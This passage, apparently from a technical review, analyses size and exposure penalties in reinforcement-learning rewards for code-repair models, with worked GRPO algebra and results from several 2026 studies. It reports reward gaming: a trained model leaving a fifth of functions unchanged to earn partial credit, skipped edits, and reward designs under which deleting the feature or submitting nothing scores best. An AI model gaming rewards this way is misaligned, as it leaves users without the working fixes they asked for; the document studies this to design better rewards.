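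Pruning found about twice as much, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of its mistakes were removing blocks whose behaviour no available test exercised, which is also how Chisel deleted safeguards. The last column makes pruning look safer than it was. The program never removed a patch's only code block, so it could not shorten 1,468 of the 2,495 patches. Nearly all of the roughly 270 failures must have been among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about one in four of the patches it could have shortened.

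TRIM did much better on the same benchmark, perhaps because it could reuse the tests the agent had run along the way, whereas Goel and colleagues could only use a test command that still worked on the finished patch. Mathai and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Flash to shorten kernel patches, and it did worse than TRIM. Depending on the agent and the input Gemini was given, between 3.8% and 44.9% of its attempts were invalid, for example because the crash came back or the patch got longer.

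Luo and colleagues trained a separate model, RECAP, to rewrite finished patches more concisely. Patches from four repair systems averaged 242% more lines than the developers' fixes before rewriting and 4% more afterward. The number of solved tasks rose slightly for three systems and fell slightly for the fourth. Across all four, RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had worked, about 7%, and repaired 121 that had failed. A version trained only to imitate examples of concise rewriting removed too much code and solved 276 tasks per system on average. The full version, which also learned from pairs in which a developer's fix was preferable to a longer rewrite, solved 332.

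Human reviewers seem to remove less than any of these methods. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12,343 functions that agents had added in merged Python pull requests. Only 2.6% of the functions were removed before the merge. Three quarters of the pull requests were never revised after opening, and in the rest, 9.9% of the functions were removed. Most of the blocks that Goel and colleagues tested were smaller than a whole function, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, if reviewers merge most of these patches unchanged, much of the unneeded code probably stays in the program.

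## How can a size or exposure metric be built into a reward?

Developers can subtract a metric from the reward for success, multiply the two together, or train the agent to keep the metric under a limit. A badly designed version rewards the agent for small patches that don't work. The penalty's weight can matter less than developers expect, because standard GRPO cancels it out whenever every attempt at a task passes.

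In the formulas below, *s* is 1 if a patch passes the task tests and 0 if it fails. The metric *m* could be the number of changed lines or added entry points, and λ is a weight the developers choose.

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest reward is:

*R* = *s* − λ*m*

*BoostAPR* (2026) trains a program repair system using scores that include such a penalty, which grows with the size of the edit up to a cap. Other metrics can replace size. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) bases one of its rewards on Pylint, a static analyser that warns about complexity as well as likely bugs.

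Without a cap, a penalty of 0.01 per changed line gives a passing patch of more than 100 lines a score below zero. An empty patch scores zero, so an agent whose task needs a patch that long would do better to submit nothing. If the penalty can't exceed 0.5, every passing patch outscores every failing one.

Even with a cap, failing patches score higher when they are small. If all eight attempts at a hard task fail, only their size separates them, and an empty patch does best. The agent would learn to give up on tasks it can't solve yet. Developers can avoid this by penalising only the patches that pass:

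*R* = *s*(1 − λ*m*)

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches for the length of a small model's reasoning on maths problems. In all three runs where the length of wrong answers affected the reward, even with a weight of 0.01, the model's reasoning shrank until accuracy fell from 88.8% to between 62% and 66%. But one of the two runs that adjusted the reward only for correct answers collapsed too. The printed formula also gives longer wrong answers a *higher* score, which contradicts the paper's explanation. I therefore trust the argument about empty patches more than this experiment.

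### Multiplying success by a size score

Developers can also multiply success by a score *q* that falls from 1 towards 0 as the patch grows:

*R* = *s* × *q*(*m*)

*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses *q* = 1/(1 + 0.33*x*), where *x* is the size of the model's edit divided by the size of the developer's. An edit as large as the developer's keeps 75% of the reward, and one twice as large keeps 60%.

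Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that, for pass/fail rewards, multiplying the test score by a size factor is the same as penalising only passing patches. The two differ when tests give partial credit. A plain penalty lets an agent make up for failed tests by shrinking its patch, whereas with multiplication, size matters less the fewer tests a patch passes.

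Partial credit can still make doing nothing attractive. Zhong and colleagues give 0.2 for code that builds, up to 0.4 for passing tests of existing behaviour, and up to 0.4 for passing tests of the new behaviour. A model that changes nothing can earn 0.6 if the old code still builds. A fully correct edit earns less than 0.6 once it is slightly more than twice the size of the developer's edit. Size is the number of changed characters multiplied by the number of changed lines, so an edit with 50% more of each than the developer's falls below 0.6.

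### Waiting until most attempts pass

A penalty may also discourage the agent from trying larger fixes while it is still learning to solve a task. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, therefore switch the penalty on only when the share of passing attempts in a group reaches a threshold *t*:

*R* = *s*(1 − λ*m*) if the pass rate is at least *t*, and *R* = *s* otherwise

A more gradual version increases the penalty's weight as the pass rate rises. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) and *The Overthinker's DIET* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) both describe length penalties of this kind. In the simplest version in *The Overthinker's DIET*, the weight is proportional to the pass rate, so a task that six of eight attempts solve gets 75% of the full penalty.

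### Using size only to break ties

Developers who never want to trade success for size can rank patches in a strict order: any passing patch beats any failing one, and the smaller of two passing patches wins. TRIM, the tool by Mathai and colleagues, follows a similar order, but only after the agent has finished. As a reward, the order could be:

*R* = *s*(1 − ε*u*)

Here *u* rises from 0 to 1 as the patch grows, and ε is a small number below 1. The same method can prioritize entry points over libraries and libraries over lines of code, so nobody has to decide how many lines an entry point is worth.

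However, a strict order among patches doesn't produce a strict order among agents, because training maximises the average reward. With ε = 0.1, an agent that passes 95% of tasks with the smallest possible patches averages 0.95, while one that passes every task with the largest patches averages 0.90. A smaller ε narrows this gap.

### Setting a limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, developers choose a limit *d* for the average of the metric, and the training program adjusts the weight to meet it. The agent still trains on *s* − λ*m*, but after each round the program updates the weight:

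λ ← max(0, λ + η(average *m* − *d*))

The step size η controls how fast the weight moves. Suppose developers allow up to 5% of patches to add a library. The weight rises if 12% do, then falls once the share drops below 5%.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapted this method to GRPO and tested it on a grid game, simulated driving and maths problems. The method lets developers specify a rate they understand instead of guessing a weight, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit. The driving model was supposed to stay within the drivable area in 99% of scenes, but did so in 92.8% in the first stage of testing, up from 78.9% before this training. In the grid game, the agent's violations rose towards the permitted rate, so a coding agent allowed a 5% violation rate might well approach it.

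A harsher alternative is to give zero reward whenever the agent commits any violation, such as adding a new route. When Girgis and colleagues did this for driving, the model's overall score fell from 0.651 to 0.612, while training with adjustable limits raised it to 0.774. They suggest that the harsh version loses too much of the training signal, because after a single violation the model gets no credit for anything it did well.

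### Should removals earn credit?

The metric can measure the whole program after a patch or only what the patch changed. If the penalty applies to every attempt, the two are equivalent under GRPO, because all attempts start from the same program and subtracting the group's average reward cancels the starting total. They differ when only passing patches are penalized. In a service with 300 entry points and a weight of 0.01 per entry point, a passing patch that adds none would score 1 − 3 = −2 under the whole-program metric, which is worse than failing. It would score 1 if the metric counted only changes.

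Developers then have to decide whether to reward reductions. The table applies several rewards to the three patches for the export route, using the invented counts from earlier. Success is worth 1, and the penalties apply to failing patches too.

| Reward | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C, if weak tests pass it | Patch C, if a test covers exports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minus 0.01 per changed line | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
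| Minus 0.2 per added entry point or library, plus 0.2 per removal | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Minus 0.2 per added entry point or library, nothing for removals | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both penalties, nothing for removals | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

If removals earn credit and the tests are weak, the agent scores highest by deleting the feature it was supposed to repair. Without that credit, Patch C ties with Patch A. The line penalty breaks the tie in A's favour, but an agent could still score 0.99 by deleting only the line that registers the route.

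A test that covers exports solves most of the problem, because Patch C then loses its point for success. If removals still earn credit, Patch C keeps 0.2, which is more than an honest attempt gets when it fails without adding or removing anything. Developers can fix this by giving the credit only to passing patches.

The metric should count additions and removals separately. Otherwise, an agent could add a debug route and avoid a penalty by deleting an unrelated one. If the reward ignores removals, the agent gets no credit for closing unused routes. When a task asks for a route to be closed, a test can check that it is gone.

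### Scaling the metric

Forty changed lines are too many to add a missing check but may be too few to add a new feature. Developers can adjust for this in several ways.

Ke and colleagues divide the number of changed lines by the length of the original program. This needs no extra information, but a program's length is a weak guide to how much of it a task should change. All attempts at a task share the same divisor, so it mainly affects how large the penalty is on one task relative to another.

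Zhong and colleagues divide by the size of the developer's patch, which is closer to the amount of code the task needs. This requires a known fix, though, and developers' patches contain unneeded code too. Division also fails for exposure, because most fixes add no entry points and the divisor would be zero. Subtraction would work better. The agent would be penalised only for entry points beyond those the developer added, so it would not be penalised for writing an upload route when the task requires one.

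Li and colleagues compare each attempt with the group's average length. This works without a known fix and becomes stricter as the agent improves. But if every attempt includes the same unnecessary library, the comparison penalizes none of them for it. Failed attempts can also distort the comparison. *Think Dense, Not Long*, a 2026 paper on efficient reasoning, shows that when failures score zero, they lower the baseline for length. If half the attempts pass, and those average 20 changed lines, GRPO in effect compares each passing patch with 10 lines.

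Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the passing attempts' sizes, as Ke and colleagues do. When the attempts are nearly the same size, one extra line then counts as a large deviation. Li and colleagues found that a method with this kind of scaling made a model cut its reasoning too far on easy maths problems. On an easier benchmark, the model's accuracy was 60.5% or 76.0%, depending on the penalty weight, compared with 88.7% with their own method. On a harder benchmark, the gap was about three points.

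### Why the penalty weight cancels

As a formula, GRPO's score for an attempt relative to its group, called the *advantage*, is the following, where std is the standard deviation:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

Suppose every attempt passes, so that *R*<sub>i</sub> = 1 − λ*m*<sub>i</sub>. The average reward is 1 − λ × mean(*m*), and the standard deviation is λ × std(*m*). Therefore:

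*A*<sub>i</sub> = −λ(*m*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*m*)) / (λ × std(*m*)) = −(*m*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*m*)) / std(*m*)

The weight cancels out. Chen and colleagues derive the same result for length penalties. Programs often add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the cancellation isn't exact for extremely small weights.

In a group with five copies of Patch A and three of the longer Patch B, a penalty on changed lines gives each Patch A an advantage of +0.77 and each Patch B −1.29, whether the penalty's weight is 0.01 or 0.0001. These advantages would be the same if Patch B were only one line longer. Five passing and three failing attempts would also get the same advantages under a test-only reward, so a passing patch with one extra line can be discouraged as strongly as a broken patch.

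The weight does matter when a group contains both passing and failing attempts. If two copies of Patch A and two of Patch B pass and four attempts fail with a score of 0, a weight of 0.01 gives Patch A an advantage of 1.40 and Patch B 0.50. With a weight of 0.0001, both get about 1.00. Most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between passing and failing scores, so a small penalty has a small effect on the advantages.

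The agent's success rate determines how often the weight cancels. If the agent passes a task 90% of the time, all eight attempts in a group pass 43% of the time. The agent learns nothing from these groups under a test-only reward, but adding even a tiny size penalty makes them produce full-strength updates.

When every attempt works, developers may want the agent to learn to prefer the smaller or less exposed patch. But the agent could also learn a general habit of writing less and apply it to tasks that need the extra code.

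The cancellation affects more than the plain penalty. It also removes ε from the tie-breaking reward, and Li and colleagues show that in their product form, passing attempts that are longer than average get a negative advantage however weak the penalty is. A pass-rate threshold doesn't help, because it turns the penalty on in exactly the groups where most or all attempts pass.

The effect is a particular problem for an adjustable limit, because lowering the weight changes nothing in these groups until the weight reaches zero. In the grid game, Girgis and colleagues combined rewards and penalties before dividing by the standard deviation. Violations fell to nearly zero instead of settling near the limit, even though the weights stayed small.

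### Variants that avoid the cancellation

Developers can leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Cursor's team does. They can instead compute separate advantages for success and for the metric, and apply the weight afterwards. They can also discard groups in which every attempt passes. The table shows the advantages in the group with five copies of Patch A and three of Patch B.

| Method | Weight 0.01: Patch A / Patch B | Weight 0.0001: Patch A / Patch B |
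| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GRPO | +0.77 / −1.29 | +0.77 / −1.29 |
| No division | +0.14 / −0.23 | +0.0014 / −0.0023 |
| Separate advantages | +0.0077 / −0.0129 | +0.00008 / −0.00013 |
| All-pass groups discarded | No update | No update |

*Dropping the division* is the only one of these methods that preserves the difference between one extra line and 37. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that it improved results when rewards were noisy and close together. But it also changes how much the agent learns from each task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the division gives relatively more weight to tasks the model almost always or almost never solves. In its simulation, standard GRPO improved on the hardest tasks, while the version without division stalled. In *GDPO* (Liu,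 Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model trained without the division to call software tools learned to make correct calls but not to follow the required format.

Chen and colleagues, Girgis and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all recommend *separate advantages*. Girgis and colleagues tested them on maths problems by rewarding short answers while setting a target for correctness. Their largest model answered 88.7% correctly with separate advantages and 73.1% when they combined the scores first. With separate advantages, the weight applies to standard deviations instead of lines, so a one-line difference can still count as much as a 37-line difference. Liu and colleagues also rescale the combined advantages across the whole batch of tasks. If every attempt in a batch passed, this rescaling would cancel the weight again.

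Li and colleagues solve this by discarding all-pass groups, in which every patch passes the tests. The filter has to look at test results because a size penalty in the reward makes the scores within these groups differ. Discarding them also removes the clearest comparisons between working patches, and an agent that solves most of its tasks would have little left to learn from.

All of these methods still apply the penalty for Patch B's debug route to the whole attempt. In *DiDPO*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assign credit more precisely by finding similar pieces of code in different attempts and comparing the rewards of the attempts that contain them. If the reward included an exposure penalty, this comparison could separate the debug route from the ownership check, since the check would also appear in patches that scored well. But they trained on task outcomes, not exposure, and their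 method would probably miss a debug route that appeared in only one attempt because it looks for recurring code.

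## What happened when models were rewarded for smaller edits?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make smaller edits while still fixing about as many bugs. Three research groups showed this in 2026, each with a different reward. But one trained model returned a fifth of the functions unchanged, and a reward that also counted complexity produced more complex code. The models were small and repaired single functions, and none of the groups checked whether smaller edits were more secure.

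### Rewarding only correctness makes edits larger

Ke and colleagues first trained a model with plain GRPO, rewarding it only for correct repairs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They tracked its *edit cost*, the number of changed lines divided by the length of the buggy program. The model repaired more programs as training went on, but its edit cost also rose, eventually passing 0.6. That is like replacing more than six lines of a ten-line function.

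In one of their examples, a function was supposed to round a number, given as text, to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. Two lines had rounding up and rounding down swapped. A model trained to make small edits corrected those two lines. The model trained only on correctness rewrote the whole function, and its version rounded negative halves the wrong way and dropped a branch that had handled empty input.

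### PRepair's results

PRepair, a system built by Ke and colleagues, makes its own training data. The model inserts bugs into correct solutions to 2,869 Python exercises, producing 32 versions of each. The researchers kept the four versions of each that differed most from one another, then dropped any that still passed the tests, which left 10,242 buggy programs.

PRepair's size penalty applies only to passing repairs, and only once enough of a group's attempts pass. In the main Python run on the larger model, the pass-rate threshold was 80% and the penalty could not exceed 0.05, so the reward for a passing repair was always at least 0.95.

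The trained models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are small by current standards. Each had to fix 164 Python functions in which people had planted bugs. A *precise fix* passes the tests and has an edit cost no higher than that of the known fix.

| Model | Training | Pass rate | Precise-fix rate | Pass rate over ten attempts |
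| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 93.8% |
| 7B | Plain GRPO | 89.8% | 47.4% | 91.9% |
| 7B | GRPO with the size penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 93.2% |
| 3B | None | 53.8% | 33.7% | 86.5% |
| 3B | Plain GRPO | 80.5% | 34.3% | 88.4% |
| 3B | GRPO with the size penalty | 79.1% | 68.0% | 81.1% |

(The last column counts a function as repaired if at least one of ten attempts passes.)

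With the penalty, about nine in ten of the 7B model's successful repairs were precise, compared with about half under plain GRPO, and its pass rate was slightly higher.

When rewarded for smaller edits, the 3B model repaired 81.1% of the functions within ten attempts, compared with 88.4% under plain GRPO and 86.5% before any training. The gap between the two trained models is about 12 of the 164 functions. The single-attempt pass rate shows little of this loss. The model repaired hardly more functions in ten attempts than in one, so its attempts at a given function must mostly have succeeded or failed together. This would hurt a system that samples several patches and keeps one that works. It could also slow further training, since a group in which every attempt fails gives GRPO no information about correctness.

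Removing the threshold made little difference. With the penalty always on at the same weight, the 7B model's pass rate was 90.7% and its precise-fix rate was 81.7%. Raising the maximum penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered these rates to 88.8% and 77.9%. The large effect of such a light penalty is consistent with the algebra of GRPO, in which the penalty's weight cancels whenever every attempt in a group passes.

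In Verilog, plain GRPO raised the 7B model's pass rate from 57.4% to 68.4% but cut its precise-fix rate from 36.7% to 8.5%. With the size penalty, the pass rate was 68.7% and the precise-fix rate was 68.1%, so nearly every successful repair was precise. Ke and colleagues made the Verilog test by having models plant bugs in programs from the same collection as the training data, which makes this result less impressive. In a more informative test, they trained on Python and tested on Verilog. Plain GRPO lowered the pass rate from 57.1% to 48.8%, while training with the size penalty left it stable.

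### Measuring excess edit distance

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) built a test from 400 Python problems with correct solutions. They planted one or two small bugs in each solution, such as an off-by-one error or a flipped comparison, so that the smallest fix was known to be undoing those bugs. The functions average about ten lines, and half the fixes change a single token.

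If *C* is the buggy function, *G* the minimal fix and *M* the model's repair, the excess edit distance is:

*E*(*M*) = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

Here *d* is the minimum number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the minimal fix replaces one of them. A repair that replaces 21 tokens and leaves the length unchanged has an excess of 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20.

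Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. Most of them found the repair with the lower excess edit distance easier to review in 94.8% of the decided cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. They favored the repair with less added cognitive complexity in 72.7% of the decided cases for ease of review and 69.2% for faithfulness.

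Counting changed lines seems to match people's judgment less well than finer measures do. In *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three computer scientists chose the more reasonable of two passing patches for each of 50 Java bugs. Agreement with the three judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.87, 0.71 and 0.65 for edit distance in characters, and 0.51, 0.36 and 0.36 for the number of changed lines. Ke and colleagues still prefer counting lines, because developers review changes line by line and replacing one token can reverse what a line does.

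Goel and colleagues point out that any measure of this kind treats every difference from the reference as unneeded, even if the model found a different fix that is just as good. To check how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 100 passing repairs with a high excess. Of the 96 they could classify, 82% contained unnecessary edits and 18% were valid alternatives. A reward based on excess edit distance would penalise both groups.

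### Is an instruction enough?

Training may be unnecessary if developers can get small edits by asking for them. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 configurations of commercial and open models, first asking each to fix the function and then adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The longer prompt lowered the average excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and reduced added cognitive complexity by 26.6%. Excess edit distance fell in all 50 configurations, and the average pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%.

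Some models hardly needed the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91.8% of the tasks with an average excess of 0.07 before anyone asked it to preserve code. GPT-5.4 passed 72.3% with an average excess of 0.39. In one case it replaced five lines with 60 to fix an off-by-one error that needed a one-line change. (Newer models have since replaced both.)

Instructions worked less well on weaker models. Zhong and colleagues gave the small open model Olmo3 7B ten detailed guidelines for minimal editing. The guidelines did not consistently make its edits smaller or more successful. When Yang and colleagues asked a 6.7B model for a minimal change, it fixed more Java bugs, but its edits became slightly larger. Ke and colleagues found that the same kind of request raised GPT-4's precise-fix rate in Verilog from 2.3% to 22.1% but lowered its pass rate from 69.5% to 56.0%.

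A developer with a capable model should therefore try instructing it to make small edits before training it to do so. The case for training is stronger where an instruction fails or where users will write their own prompts. Luo and colleagues' comparison of 28 repair systems raises some doubt about relying on instructions, since the systems with instructions to keep patches small didn't produce smaller ones than the others. However, those systems worked on whole projects, which have much more to change than a ten-line function.

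### What the extra code does

To find out what models add, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs from five leading models. Each repair had an excess of at least 0.5 and could get several labels.

| Kind of extra change | Share of repairs |
| --- | --- |
| Defensive checks: added validation or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Rewrites: solving the task again instead of fixing the bug | 63.2% |
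| Changed behaviour: different outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Extra features, such as plot labels | 23.6% |
| Backup resources, such as hardcoded data | 3.2% |

Defensive checks were slightly more common than rewrites across all 530 repairs, but only because of GPT-5.5's own 213 repairs. Among the other 317, 69.7% were rewrites and 53.0% added defensive checks.

This matters for security because programmers often stop attacks by checking input. In one repair, GPT-5.5 only needed to correct a condition so that a function would accept numbers given as text, but it added handling for several other input formats, a check for infinite values and new plot labels. Most of that is unnecessary in a plotting function. A similar check might be worth having in code that reads data from untrusted sources, but a reward for small edits would discourage it as strongly as it discourages new plot labels.

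Training models not to change behaviour is easier to justify. If a repair changes what a function returns and nobody notices, it can break code elsewhere that relies on the old output, including code that controls who may see a file.

### Comparing training methods

Zhu and colleagues then trained a 4B model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to make minimal repairs. They used 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted bugs, and tested the result both on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds. They compared four methods:

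- *Supervised training* showed the model the minimal fixes and trained it to reproduce them.
- *Filtered supervised training* had the model write eight repairs for each program, then trained it on the three passing ones closest to the known fix.
- *Preference training* used the same eight attempts and taught the model to prefer the passing repair with the smallest edit to the one with the largest.
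- *Reinforcement learning* gave a passing repair a reward of 0.1 − *E*, and a failed one −0.2.

| Method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new kinds of bug | Excess edit distance, new kinds of bug | General coding score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Filtered supervised | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
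| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The last column shows scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of ordinary programming. The untrained model scored 32.6% on it. The excess edit distances include only passing repairs.

The model trained with supervised learning did very well at first, but its pass rate fell by half when it was tested on different bugs. It had apparently learned to undo particular kinds of planted bug. It also lost almost half of its general coding score. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept its general coding score. Of the three methods that still worked on new bugs, reinforcement learning produced the smallest edits.

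In a second comparison, with exactly one planted bug per program, the untrained model passed 74.5% of the tasks with an excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning, it passed 75.3% with an excess of 0.024. The reward therefore changed how the model fixed bugs much more than how many it fixed. Adjusting only a small set of added parameters worked about as well as retraining the whole model, which also suggests that the model learned a preference more than a skill.

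The reward penalizes excess editing harshly. When *E* exceeds 0.3, a passing repair scores below −0.2, which is worse than the score for failing. GPT-5.4's average passing repair, with an excess of 0.39, would therefore have scored lower than a failure. The rule did little visible harm here because every bug had a tiny fix. On a task that needs a large change, the known fix would also be large, but subtracting its size would prevent a large penalty only if the model found a solution of about the same size.

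Supervised training doesn't always fail in this way. Yang and colleagues trained models on 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected programs, but gave double weight to the tokens that the two versions share. This penalized errors in copying unchanged code more than errors in the changed part. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, doubling the weight raised a 6.7B model's pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut its average edit from 111 characters to 81. Quadrupling the weight undid most of the benefit, with a pass rate of 8.2% and an average edit of 107 characters, apparently because the model learned less about what to change.

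### A complexity penalty made code more complex

Zhu and colleagues also varied the reward. The table gives results on new kinds of bug.

| What the reward measured | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit distance | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit distance and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
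| Correctness and edit distance | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Adding cognitive complexity to the reward made every measure worse, including cognitive complexity itself. Repairs added an average of 0.769 points of complexity, about four times as many as with the standard reward in the last row, and more than when the reward ignored both size and complexity. The edits were also two to three times as large as with the other edit-distance rewards.

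Zhu and colleagues suggest that the complexity score is too coarse for small repairs. Most of the planted bugs can be fixed without adding or removing a branch, so good repairs tend to get the same score. The score also changes in whole points, while the differences in edit distance are mostly small fractions. Depending on the weights, a noisy complexity term could have outweighed the more precise edit-distance term. That would explain why edits grew, but not why complexity rose above the level in the first row.

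This is one result with one small model, and a different weight might have worked. But it directly tested adding a complexity score to a repair model's reward, and the outcome was bad. Penalising edit distance alone reduced complexity much more, presumably because a model that changes little code has few chances to add branches.

The second row also needs a caveat. A reward for edit distance alone did almost as well as the standard reward, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how they built the tasks, in which the correct solution is the one with a minimal edit. In real projects, an edit can easily be the right size and still be incorrect.

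### Transfer to real Java bugs

Training on planted Python bugs carried over to real Java bugs. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on Defects4J bugs that developers had fixed within a single method.

| Model | Pass rate | Tokens changed | Excess edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, untrained | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
| 4B, trained | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
| 14B, untrained | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
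| 14B, trained | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

The pass rates stayed nearly the same, while the number of changed tokens fell by about a third for the smaller model and a seventh for the larger one. But the models fixed so few bugs that these averages cover only the easiest cases. They can't show whether a habit of making small edits would hinder fixes for harder bugs, which may need larger changes.

### Crocodil and the payoff for doing nothing

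Zhong and colleagues designed Crocodil for models that edit code another model wrote. Models tend to make larger edits to such code than to their own, as four open models did in 14 of 16 comparisons. The tasks came from real changes to projects written in Rust. A model had to update a function of 20 to 200 lines, and tests checked both the old behaviour and the new. The researchers trained Olmo3 7B, the model that made the largest edits, on 355 tasks.

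Crocodil's reward is a test score multiplied by a size factor. The test score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for existing behaviour and up to 0.4 for new behaviour. The size factor is 0.75 when the edit is as large as the developer's.

Training cut the number of changed characters by 41% to 51%, depending on which open model had written the code. Across all 1,881 test tasks, the share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.2% to 20.2%. Success fell only on code that Olmo3 7B had written itself, from 24.1% to 20.3%.

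However, much of the reduction came from edits that didn't work. On tasks the model solved both before and after training, the average edit shrank by 20% for code written by Qwen3.5 and by 33% for code written by GPT-OSS. For code written by Olmo3.1 32B, it grew from 94 characters to 96.

The trained model also returned 19.94% of the functions unchanged, although every task required a change. The reward helps explain this, because the size factor barely reduces it for an unchanged function. The table compares the reward for an unchanged function with the rewards for other outcomes.

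| Outcome | Test score | Size factor | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full success, same size as the developer's edit | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Full success, twice that size | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| No change, still builds and passes the old tests | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Edit of the developer's size that adds no new behaviour | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Edit that doesn't build | 0 | any | 0 |

A perfect edit therefore earns only 0.15 more than doing nothing. If a failed edit breaks the build, trying is worthwhile only when the model has about an 80% chance of full success (0.6 ÷ 0.75). If a failed edit keeps the old behaviour, the model needs about a 50% chance, but Olmo3 7B's was closer to 20%.

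By that calculation, the model should have stopped editing altogether. It didn't, probably because an unchanged function usually earned much less than 0.6. Only 120 of the 375 unchanged functions (32%) built, presumably because the rest of the developer's change had altered the code around them. Leaving them unchanged therefore earned at most 0.6 × 0.32, or about 0.19, on average. That may still have been the best option available, since the untrained model's outputs built only 25% of the time on the same tasks. These figures come from the test tasks, but the researchers made the training tasks in much the same way.

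Developers could remove most of the incentive by giving credit for building and for passing old tests only when an edit also passes at least one new test. An unchanged function would then earn nothing.

The trained model also did some tasks only partly, or not at all. In one task, a project had renamed an error type from `LexError` to `Reject`, and a function had to be updated to use the new name. The untrained model made the change, but the trained model kept the old name and broke an unrelated line. Zhong and colleagues saw this repeatedly with renames, and think the size penalty makes the model more likely to skip changes that seem minor. In other cases the penalty helped. When asked to add one line for a new type of processor, the untrained model also invented a type definition that didn't compile, while the trained model added only the line.

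A separate penalty can discourage skipped changes. *AiXapply* (2026) describes a model that merges a suggested edit into a full file. The model's reward penalises incomplete edits with a weight of 0.25 and unwanted changes elsewhere with a weight of 0.35. These penalties are easier to apply to merging than to bug fixing, because in merging the correct final file is known.

Rewarding models for more edits can also go wrong. For *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), developers trained nine models with a bonus for proposing several edits at once and nine without it. In offline tests, the models trained with the bonus typically proposed more edits, but a smaller share of their edits were valid or accepted. The developers concluded that they should drop the bonus.

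### Small models and single functions

The models in these experiments had between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. Larger models might need less training to edit precisely, as Claude Opus 4.7's results suggest, or might find more ways to exploit the reward. Most of the models also had only one chance to write a repair. Unlike coding agents, they didn't search a project, run tests or revise their work over many steps, so they had no opportunity to leave behind debugging code or abandoned attempts.

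*BoostAPR* is a partial exception. It trained a 32B model to write patches for whole projects, using scores that included a capped penalty for large edits, and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the model solved rose by 22.9 percentage points to 40.7%. But the training also included worked examples from a stronger model and two learned reward models, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the size penalty, which could even have reduced the gain.

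None of these experiments counted vulnerabilities, entry points, libraries or permissions. Most of the tasks were also poor tests of attack surface. A model that repairs a ten-line function has little reason to add a route or change the account a service runs under, so it would rarely add anything like Patch B's debug route. A better test would use whole web services and count the routes and libraries that agents add with and without the reward.

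## What happened when models were rewarded for passing security checks?

When researchers reward a model for passing security checks, more of its code passes them, and the code usually still works if the model is also rewarded for working code. Rewarding a model only for working code can make its code far less secure. Most of the evidence comes from small models writing short programs. For agents that work on whole projects, reinforcement learning has so far improved results by only a few percentage points over training them to imitate secure examples.

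### Analysers and trained detectors

Developers can get a security score from a static analyser or from a language model they have trained to detect vulnerabilities. An analyser applies fixed rules, so it can only find flaws that someone has written a rule for. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), GitHub's analyser CodeQL covered only some of the weakness types the study set out to check. Analysers are also well known for high false-alarm rates, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026). Fixed rules work poorly for access control, so an analyser would probably not detect that the export route lacks an ownership check.

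Security checks used during training also need to be fast. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, had to score 2,560 programs at every training step, ten attempts at each of 256 tasks. They found that analysers were slower and less accurate than a trained detector on comparable hardware. Many analysers also need code that compiles, and a single C function often doesn't compile on its own.

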